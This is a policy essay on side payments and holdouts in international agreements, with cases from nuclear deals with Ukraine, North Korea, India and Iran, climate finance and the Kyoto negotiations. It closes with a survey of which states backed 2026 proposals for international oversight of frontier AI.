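Ukraine's arsenal was less useful than its size suggested. Pifer (2016) reports in *The Trilateral Process* that the Russian and Ukrainian governments both said neither could launch the long-range missiles alone. Russia had also removed the firing devices from warheads in storage. Soon after independence, senior rocket officers told Ukrainian officials that many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s and that maintaining a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars. The Ukrainian government kept this assessment quiet, perhaps because publishing it would weaken its bargaining position.

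Ukraine first faced the commitment problem in 1992, when it sent Russia its tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons without agreeing a price for the uranium in them. President Leonid Kravchuk briefly halted the shipments because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. Ukraine then spent two years asking to be paid for uranium it had already handed over. Russia eventually agreed, but only because Ukraine still had its strategic (long-range) warheads and made payment a condition of giving them up.

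In November 1993, Ukraine's parliament approved START I, the treaty reducing Soviet and American strategic weapons, but said that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42 per cent of the warheads on its territory. It also made eliminating the weapons conditional on financial help and security guarantees. American officials were dismayed, although a former Ukrainian diplomat later said that parliament's resolution had usefully listed what the two sides still had to settle.

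The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine reached a deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would send Ukraine 100 tons of low-enriched uranium as reactor fuel in the same period. The remaining warheads and fuel would follow over matching periods, and Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle the warheads.

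Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The advance cost Washington little because it came out of what the United States already owed Russia under a contract to buy uranium from dismantled weapons. Washington also promised Ukraine at least $175 million to destroy missiles and silos. By March it had committed $177 million and intended to add $175 million more, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994).

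The presidents put two sensitive promises in private letters instead of publishing them. Ukraine promised that every warhead would be gone by 1 June 1996, a pace its parliament might have opposed. Russia promised to pay for the tactical weapons, and publicity might have led other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. Russia later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt. Some of that debt might never have been repaid, so the write-off probably cost Russia less than the debt's face value.

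The exchange worked. Russia received the first 60 warheads in March 1994, and fuel began to reach Ukraine in April. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt threatened to stop the last shipments, but the two governments settled it and the final trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline. Ukraine could no longer enforce payment once the shipments were complete.

Ukraine wanted security guarantees, but James Baker, then US secretary of state, had been reluctant to give it any special commitment. American officials therefore repackaged promises that Ukraine would have received anyway as a member of the NPT and of the European security conference. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the American delegation read a statement into the negotiating record that the shared word meant "assurance". The other two delegations confirmed this. At the presidents' meeting,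 however, a participant spoke of "full guarantees of security", according to a record held by the National Security Archive.

Ukraine joined the NPT in Budapest on 5 December 1994, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of assurances the same day. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

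On the twentieth anniversary of the Moscow deal, Pifer, who had worked on it as an American official, called it a "win-win-win outcome" in *Getting Rid of Nukes*. Weeks later, Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in March 2014, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend, and in 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, although the memorandum required neither. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) says that the two countries did not do enough to stop Russia.

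The parties delivered every part of the bargain that they could count and exchange within two and a half years. The commitment meant to last indefinitely failed once Russia decided to break it, because Ukraine had already given up the weapons it had traded for it. Keeping the weapons would not necessarily have been wiser. Ukraine would first have had to gain control of them and then replace them within about a decade, with a collapsing economy and probably without Western aid. Pifer adds that few people in 1994 expected a major war with Russia. Ukraine might have done better to hold out for a stronger commitment, but there is little sign Washington would have given one.

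### North Korea: a freeze for reactors and oil

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for energy. Under the Agreed Framework, it shut down its small reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors, which could together have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. It let inspectors monitor the freeze and kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage without extracting their plutonium.

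In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running, and it promised steps towards normal trade and diplomatic relations. A new organisation called KEDO, founded by the United States, South Korea and Japan, would build the reactors. South Korea agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the estimated $4.6 billion cost, and Japan promised $1 billion.

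The order of steps gave each side some protection. North Korea froze its plants at the start but did not have to dismantle them until the new reactors were nearing completion. It had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production before it received the key nuclear components. So for several years, North Korea could restart its plants if the payments stopped, and its partners could stop building if it cheated.

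Both sides fell behind on their promises. Congress was slow to fund the oil, and some deliveries arrived late. The United States did not substantially ease sanctions until 2000. KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, only months before the target year. Meanwhile, North Korea had been seeking equipment to enrich uranium, which offered a second route to a bomb, one that inspectors at Yongbyon could not see.

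American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. KEDO cancelled the reactors, with about a third of the work done, a few months before North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

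The freeze kept North Korea from producing plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, a substantial return on the oil. But it left the plants and fuel rods in place, so North Korea could quickly undo most of what its partners had paid for. It is unclear whether faster payment would have saved the deal. North Korea may have pursued enrichment as insurance regardless, or because it doubted that the reactors would ever arrive.

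### India: trade without giving up the bomb

India gave up much less than the other three states. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian plants to inspection. India later classified 14 of its 22 reactors, including some still under construction, as civilian. It kept its weapons, the other eight reactors and its fast-breeder programme outside inspection, and repeated an existing voluntary pledge not to test.

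In return, the United States offered to restore nuclear trade and to persuade the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow it. The steps had to happen in order. India published its separation plan in March 2006, and the IAEA's Board approved its inspection agreement in August 2008. The suppliers exempted India from their rules in September, and Congress approved the American agreement in October. India then put the listed reactors under safeguards in stages, finishing in 2014, so it could see whether the suppliers had changed their rules before it opened most of its plants to inspection.

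After Congress tightened export law in 1978, the United States stopped sending fuel for the two power reactors it had supplied to India. This time India obtained American support for building a fuel reserve, and its agreement with the IAEA refers to "corrective measures" India may take if foreign supplies stop. India has never explained what these measures would be. The United States kept the right to end the cooperation and ask for its equipment back, and it made clear that another nuclear test would put the trade at risk.

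The two governments have largely kept to the agreement. India has bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, which helped reactors that had been running well below capacity for lack of fuel. India has not tested another nuclear device. American companies expected large reactor orders, but a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, and no American company has completed a reactor in India since the deal.

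This bargain was easier to keep because it hardly changed either side's bargaining power. India still had its weapons, and the suppliers could still stop selling. It also secured less restraint. Critics argue that imported fuel for civilian reactors lets India save its own scarce uranium for bombs. India also gained access to much of the technology promised in Article IV on easier terms than the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon members.

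### Iran: limits for sanctions relief

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It reduced its stock of enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms, mostly by shipping it to Russia, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that, after these steps, Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

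Iran made most of the agreed changes to its nuclear program before it received sanctions relief. The relief came on 16 January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed the changes, and included access to tens of billions of dollars frozen in foreign banks. The agreement also protected the payers if Iran later cheated. Any of them could complain to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions if another permanent member wanted them back.

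Iran had much less protection if a payer left. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. It was a political commitment, not a treaty approved by the Senate, so he needed nobody's consent. The other parties stayed in, but they could not replace what Iran had lost. European banks and companies stopped doing business with Iran because they feared American penalties, and a payment channel that European governments set up handled very little trade.

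Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them in steps, saying it would reverse each step if it received the promised relief. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Talks to restore the agreement failed. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in September Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions.

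The order of payment is hard to blame for the collapse, since both sides had delivered and had benefited for more than two years. The deal's weakness was that the United States, the most important payer, could leave with little immediate harm to itself. Trump argued that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. These were real objections, but they concerned the terms the United States had accepted in 2015 rather than Iran's compliance with them.

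### When payers keep their promises

In *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025), Ethan Kapstein of Princeton examines when states can credibly offer side payments. He starts from the fact that no authority can enforce an agreement between states, so a sensible recipient values a promised payment at less than its face value. According to a summary by Princeton SPIA, the university's policy school, he reviewed existing work on game theory and international agreements, especially environmental ones, and compared the theories with what happened in practice, but did not collect new cases.

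Kapstein found that both sides are more likely to keep an agreement when the payment is a light political or economic burden. The sides must also want different things from the agreement, so that one values it enough to pay and the other can accept the money as compensation. Side payments may fail if countries can free-ride or if either government lacks credibility. Kapstein thinks of them as continuing payments rather than a single transfer, because a state may need ongoing reasons to stay in. He expects them to be small because the payer has to keep paying.

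Kapstein's distinction between political and economic cost helps explain Iran. Sanctions relief cost the American treasury very little, but it was a political liability for any president whose supporters disliked the deal. The $60 million advance to Russia had a low economic and political cost. Kapstein's finding is limited because a small payment may not be enough for a state that is giving up something valuable, and a review of existing studies cannot show how often that happens.

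Climate finance is an example of payers falling short. At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, from public and private sources, to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They tied the offer to meaningful cuts and to openness about what recipients were doing. Nobody assigned a share to each donor, so each could leave the others to make up the difference.

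The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the donors' count, put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. It first passed the target in 2022, at $115.9 billion, two years late:

| What the OECD counted in 2022 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Public money given directly by governments | 41.0 |
| Public money through development banks and funds | 50.6 |
| Private investment that public money had helped to attract | 21.9 |
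| Export credits | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **115.9** |

About 69 per cent of the public money was loans, which the official total counts at face value. If a country borrows $100 million for 20 years at 5 per cent interest when it would otherwise have to pay 7 per cent, its repayments, discounted at 7 per cent, are worth about $79 million today. The lender has therefore given it about $21 million, but the official total rises by $100 million. Oxfam, which counts only the gift portion of each loan and gives less weight to projects that have little to do with climate, estimated the real value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion.

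The 2009 promise was to "mobilise" money, and donors can fairly say that it never specified that all of it would be grants. That wording also left room for disagreement about whether they had kept the promise. In 2015 India's finance ministry rejected an OECD estimate of $62 billion for the previous year, saying that only $2.2 billion had demonstrably reached recipients from dedicated climate funds. The Multilateral Fund avoided much of this argument by assigning each donor a share and agreeing a list of costs. In 2024 developed countries agreed to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again from a mixture of sources and without individual shares.

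### Ways to make a promise easier to trust

Paying in stages reduces how much either side can lose at once. In the example at the start of this section, the two states could divide the programme into ten parts, each worth 4 to the owner and 10 to the rival, and price each part at 6. If the rival refused to pay for the first part, it would save 6 but miss out on a gain of 4 on each of the other nine, or 36 in total.

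The rival still has no reason to pay for the tenth part, because nothing follows it. An owner that foresees this will keep the tenth part, which removes the rival's reason to pay for the ninth, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first. Staging therefore works best if both sides also expect other benefits to continue afterwards. Ukraine expected Western aid and trade, and Russia wanted to settle other disputes with Ukraine, such as the division of the Black Sea Fleet.

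Of the four bargains, Ukraine's used stages most thoroughly, with monthly schedules for both warheads and fuel. Iran's interim deal of 2013 was also staged, releasing $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in eight instalments over about six months. Two of the instalments, worth $450 million each, depended on Iran diluting its more highly enriched uranium. Both sides kept to the deal, and it gave them time to negotiate the larger agreement. North Korea's framework had stages too, but most of its value lay in two reactors that North Korea couldn't use until they were finished, and after eight years they were only partly built.

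Another solution is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the other side delivers. The clearest success came in January 1981, when Iran released 52 American hostages. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an Algerian central bank account at the Bank of England. Algeria told the bank to distribute the money once the hostages had left Iran. Neither side had to trust the other, because the United States no longer controlled the money and Iran would not receive any until the hostages were out.

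None of the four nuclear bargains put its main payment in escrow. Reactor fuel and oil could perhaps have been stored in a third country, but trade and sanctions relief cannot be deposited in an account. Escrow also requires a holder who is independent of both sides. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed to stop Iran from using it.

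Joint boards can settle disputes about whether a party has kept its promises, but they have less power to stop a government from leaving. All parties to the Iran agreement sat on a commission that handled technical questions well until 2018, but it could not stop the United States from withdrawing that year. North Korea had no seat on KEDO's board, so it could not vote on the pace or budget of the reactors it was waiting for.

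Jointly owned plants have a similar weakness. In the 1970s the United States suggested that Iran, then ruled by the Shah, reprocess its reactor fuel only in a plant run with other countries. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, reports that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately called the idea a "fraud". He thought that if the host expelled its foreign partner, the partner might not protest, for fear of damaging its other interests. Iran's negotiators rejected the plan.

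A state that can reverse its concessions can respond if the other side stops paying. North Korea kept its plants, Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges into storage, and India kept its military programme. This made it safer for them to agree, but it also meant that the payers were getting delay more than disarmament. When the North Korean and Iranian deals broke down, both states rebuilt what they had given up and went further. The delay may still be worth paying for if it is long enough, as eight years without new North Korean plutonium arguably was.

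Security assurances are hard to protect in any of these ways. A state needs them most after it has disarmed, so it can't receive them in instalments beforehand, and no bank can hold them. The closest substitute is a commitment that would be damaging and embarrassing for the protector to abandon. The United States made such a commitment by stationing large forces in West Germany and South Korea, but Ukraine received only a signed memorandum and a promise to consult.

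## Holding out for a larger payment

A reluctant state may refuse an offer that it trusts and that covers its costs, in case a better one follows. A state that delays joining for this reason is called a holdout. China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and got a fund in 1990, so waiting can lead to a better offer, whatever the motive.

In the earlier worked example, a state needed at least 25 to join a treaty, and its membership was worth 90 to three others. How much more than 25 it can ask for depends partly on whether the others can do without it. If another country would make the same cuts for 35, the state cannot ask for more than 35. The limit is higher if the treaty cannot start without the state. Suppose the other three would gain a further 60 from each other's cuts once the treaty took effect. They would then lose 150 if the state refused, so it could ask for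 almost that much.

The price also depends on how patient each side is. In a standard economic model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers in quick succession and divide the gain in inverse proportion to their discount rates. If the payers discount the future at 10 per cent a year and the state at 2 per cent, the state gets five-sixths of the 65 in dispute, which brings the price to about 79.

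The payers usually don't know the state's true minimum either. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 25 or 70, and they can make one final offer. An offer of 70 is sure to succeed and leaves them 20. An offer of 25 leaves them 65 but works only half the time, so it is worth 32.50 on average, and they will choose it. If the state really needs 70, it refuses, and everyone loses a deal that could have benefited them. The payers would offer 70 only if they thought it at least 69 per cent likely that the state needed that much. A state that needs 25 therefore has good reason to make the payers think it needs 70.

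The state can misjudge the payers too. Suppose it believes there is a two-in-three chance that its membership is worth 90 to them and a one-in-three chance that it is worth 60. Asking for 60 gives it a guaranteed profit of 35. Asking for 90 gives it a profit of 65 two times in three, or about 43 on average, so it asks for 90, and one time in three the payers refuse. The state could then lower its demand, but that is hard for a government that has told its public that anything less would be an insult.

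### When outsiders expect payment

Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, showed how the mere expectation of payment can discourage countries from committing themselves to cut emissions. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each country decides whether to commit. Those that do choose the emissions that suit them as a group, while each outsider suits itself.
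2. Once membership is settled, the members gain by paying outsiders to cut as well. They offer each outsider just enough to cover its loss, and they share the bill.
3. A member that leaves escapes its share of the bill. The remaining members still buy almost the same cuts from the outsiders, and the country that left enjoys those cuts for free.
4. Countries therefore stay out until the group is very small. A small group counts the benefit to only a few members, so it makes small cuts itself and buys small cuts from everyone else.

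In one version of their numerical example there are 100 identical countries, and the best outcome for all of them together would be a 60 per cent cut. A country that ignored the damage altogether would emit 1 unit. The figures for individual countries below follow from the paper's formulas:

| | No payments | Payments to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that commit | 54 | 3 |
| Emissions of each member | 0.676 | 0.982 |
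| Emissions of each outsider | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| Total emissions | 82.2 | 97.6 |

With payments, every outsider cuts emissions a little more, but this does not make up for losing 51 committed members. If the original 54 started paying the others, a member that left would save 27 times as much in payments as it would lose from the outsiders' slightly higher emissions. The effect is weaker in small groups. With ten countries, nine commit without payments and six with them, and with eight or fewer, all commit either way.

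The result depends heavily on the assumption that staying out harms a country, through effects such as embarrassment or lost trade, and that this harm grows with the number of members. This harm keeps the 54 countries together. In its absence, the same formulas give three committed countries without payments and two with them, and payments then reduce total emissions slightly, from 99.4 to 98.2.

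Hoel and Schneider also assume that countries decide once and for all, that damage rises in proportion to emissions, and that countries differ only in what staying out costs them. They expected repeated decisions to increase cooperation both with and without payments, but did not model this. Two other simplifications probably lead them to understate the problem. They keep the cost of staying out the same with and without payments, although payments might make staying out more respectable. They also assume that outsiders accept the minimum price, when real ones might bargain for more.

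Petrakis and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, are more hopeful about payments. They start with a group of countries that can commit to cooperating and look for conditions under which its payments would persuade the others to join. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that success follows almost trivially once a model assumes committed payers. The disagreement is mostly about whether these countries would keep paying if they were free to stop.

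Members could try to prevent holding out by promising never to pay outsiders. But once membership is settled, paying would make members better off, so outsiders have little reason to believe the promise.

### Forest allowances at Bonn and Marrakesh

The Kyoto Protocol came to depend on a few states when the United States rejected it in March 2001. After that, any states that together had more than 8.9 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions could block it. Russia could do so alone. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, needed either Canada (3.3) or Australia (2.1). Canada and Australia could not block the treaty even together, but the four countries bargained as a bloc. Dessai (2001), in *The climate regime from The Hague to Marrakech*, reports that they became known as the "Gang of Four".

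Canada, Japan and Russia wanted, among other things, credit for their forests. The Kyoto Protocol let a country count some of the carbon absorbed by its managed forests towards its emissions target, but negotiators still had to decide how much. At Bonn in July 2001, they allowed Canada 12 million tonnes of carbon a year, Japan 13 million and Russia 17 million. Japan's target was a 6 per cent cut from its 1990 emissions, and its forest allowance equalled roughly 4 per cent of those emissions, or about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

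The allowances supposedly came from a formula, but a day after the ministers agreed on them, Russia held up the talks by asking for its allowance to be doubled. It raised the demand again at Marrakesh that autumn. On 8 November the ministers leading the talks proposed a package. Most regional groups, including the European Union and the developing countries, accepted it, but the four and their allies rejected it. After two more days of bargaining, Russia had an allowance of 33 million tonnes, Japan had secured a faster return to emissions trading for suspended countries, and several reporting rules were weaker. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 October* (2001) described the market for a treaty that governments would ratify as "very much a buyers market".

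Russia gained less than its effort suggests. An extra 16 million tonnes of carbon a year for five years comes to about 290 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only 5 per cent of the surplus allowances Russia already expected to have. Dessai found the demand hard to understand, because more credits would lower the price of all of them. Perhaps Russia pressed it simply because it had so little to lose by asking.

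The concessions did more harm to the climate. Dessai cites early modelling that estimated the annual cut at 755 million tonnes of carbon under the original treaty and 130 million after Bonn. The American withdrawal accounted for 520 million of the difference. The concessions accounted for the remaining 105 million, about 45 per cent of the cut the treaty could still have achieved without the United States.

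Dessai still thought the deal worthwhile, since it settled the rules and gave governments something they could ratify. Japan and Canada ratified the treaty in 2002. But the concessions did not bind anyone to ratify, and the treaty still needed Russia's ratification, so Russia could seek further concessions. It waited until 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011.

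### Paying too much for a waste gas

Overpaying can also worsen the problem the payment was meant to solve. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Buyers in rich countries used the credits to meet their emissions limits.

Some of the cheapest credits came from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 has about 12,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), so destroying one tonne earned about 12,000 credits. Destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At €10 per credit,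 a factory would receive €120,000 for a tonne that cost it less than €12,000 to destroy.

The gap arose because all credits sold in one market, regardless of what they cost to produce. Wara (2006), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, found that the credit price had become tied to the EU's carbon market and was 10 to 100 times the cost of most of the reductions. His 2007 article in Nature, *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, brought the problem to a wider audience. A Macmillan textbook reports his calculations that in some years companies earned more than twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

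Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. According to the textbook, some plants deliberately ran less efficient processes to make more waste.

In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found the same behaviour in Russia, where factories could earn credits under a similar Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a plant in Perm that made sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, for use in electrical equipment. Its waste of this gas rose from 2 per cent of its useful output before it could earn credits to 16.9 per cent from 2008 to 2010. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. According to Carbon Pulse's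 *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised production of the gases to unprecedented levels.

However, Carbon Pulse reports a study of the 19 HFC-23 projects in developing countries, which together earned over 540 million credits, that found some projects received too many credits and others too few, and that the errors may have cancelled out. If so, the errors did less harm to the atmosphere than critics feared, though the buyers still paid many times what the cuts had cost.

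Wara counts the mechanism as a political success despite the waste, because it drew developing countries into the Kyoto system, especially the fast-growing ones whose help mattered most. A smaller payment might have done the same, since any price comfortably above €1 would have made HFC-23 destruction profitable. High payments also give governments a reason to oppose a simple ban on releasing the gas, because a ban would end the income.

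### Ways to discourage holding out

Payers can set the price by formula, as the Multilateral Fund does when it pays only incremental costs. Wara proposed something similar for HFC-23, with a separate agreement for each type of gas and payments much closer to cost. A formula shifts the argument from shares to the figures used in the formula. Some HFC-23 plants increased production in the years that would set their baselines, and Russia refused the number it had been given at Bonn.

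Another approach is to let the offer expire, but the day after the deadline, the payers in the worked example could still gain up to 65 by reopening it. The Marrakesh package of 8 November lasted two days, and members of the World Trade Organization have extended the patent deadline for the poorest countries three times. An expiry date is easier to believe when the money will be gone, as with a fixed fund that pays the first states to join. Such a fund works if one state's membership is as useful as another's, but fails if the last state to join is essential to the treaty.

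Payers can also promise early joiners any better terms that latecomers get. Suppose four states have joined for 25 each, and a fifth, also worth 90 to the payers, demands 80. Paying it would mean giving the other four an extra 55 each, for a total cost of 300, so the payers can credibly refuse. The promise also protects states that join promptly from looking foolish later. But if the fifth state really does need 45, admitting it would cost 45 plus an extra 20 for each of the others, or 125. The payers would have to turn away a state they could have recruited profitably without the promise.

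The rule for entry into force also matters. If Kyoto had required 45 per cent of emissions instead of 55, Russia could not have blocked it alone after the United States withdrew, though Russia and Australia together still could have. But the lower threshold would also have allowed the treaty to bind Europe and Japan while the two largest industrialised emitters stayed out, and some governments might have refused to ratify on those terms.

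A strict rule discourages free-riding. If the treaty among the ten identical states starts only when all ten have joined, none can gain by staying out. But the last state to ratify can withhold a gain of 20 from each of the other nine, or 180 in total, and can demand a share of it. If the treaty needs only nine, no state can block it alone, but each has reason to hope it will be the one left out. Negotiators have to decide whether free-riders or holdouts worry them more.

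When only members get benefits such as trade or technology, states lose more by holding out. Exclusion has little effect on a state that can supply itself, and members may not keep excluding a state with a large market. Nuclear suppliers eventually exempted India from their rules although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other outsiders have probably noticed the exemption.

### When a demand is fair

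A state that demands a high payment sometimes has a good case, though all of these measures treat such demands as a problem. A state that receives exactly 25 in the worked example is no better off than before, while the others keep the whole gain of 65. An equal division would give it 57.50, and asking for that is hardly extortion, especially if the others caused most of the damage. Refusing to join may also be the only way a poor state can make richer ones listen.

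A good way to tell a fair claim from a tactical one is to ask whether the state would accept the same rule for every country in its position. China and India demanded that rich countries pay the incremental costs of developing countries in general, but Russia received its 33 million tonnes through a separate decision that applied only to Russia.

Timing can also help show whether a state is holding out for a larger payment. Russia sought to double its forest credits between July and November 2001, though its forests had barely changed, which suggests that it was using its leverage. Canada and Japan, however, had sought generous forest credits at The Hague in November 2000, before the American withdrawal gave them leverage, so they did not invent their claims to exploit it. Timing can also mislead, because a weak state with a long-standing grievance may raise it only when other states need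 its participation.

A state with a fair claim should also be willing to let others check its figures. Russia wanted larger forest credits while trying to remove the requirement to submit an inventory of its forests, although Dessai notes that Russia apparently lacked the capacity to meet the reporting rules. The last test, possible only after payment, is whether the state joins once others have met its stated complaint. If it does, the complaint was probably genuine, but if it raises a new one, it was probably holding out for a larger payment.

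## Who would have to be persuaded to join an AI agency

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the closest thing yet to an official proposal for an AI agency. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, asks companies to test their most advanced models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

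The signatories did not promise to join such a body. Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the capability levels. Signing it demands very little of a government, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to which states would accept inspections.

The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The only help they specify is access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions. That would help a government judge whether a model is safe, but it would not give it chips, cheap models or money. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was vague, but it did promise an exchange of the technology itself.

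### Who has signed

Reports give different totals, partly because they count different things. The launch list has 22 names, including two Finnish names and the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch, perhaps because another country had signed by then.

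Eleven of the 20 countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American country signed at the launch, nor did the United States, China, Britain or France.

The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards, but does not name them. That would bring the total to about 30. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, though a government can attend without signing. Singapore's prime minister suggested that interested countries start with a pilot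 scheme for reporting AI failures and near misses, as aviation does. Experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms.

France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which it signed on 9 November with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the French group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did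 not sign.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A commentary in IPS Journal reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". His point is a weak argument against an agency on its own, because independent testing and incident reports are among the best ways for governments to understand the technology.

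An agency with compulsory testing would also demand more of American companies than their own government does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

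Trump does not oppose every agreement, however. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He seems to object more to rules made by a global body than to promises exchanged with a rival.

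China is friendlier to international bodies, especially those it helps to design. It is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. But none of these statements commits China to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

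### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It launched the group in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

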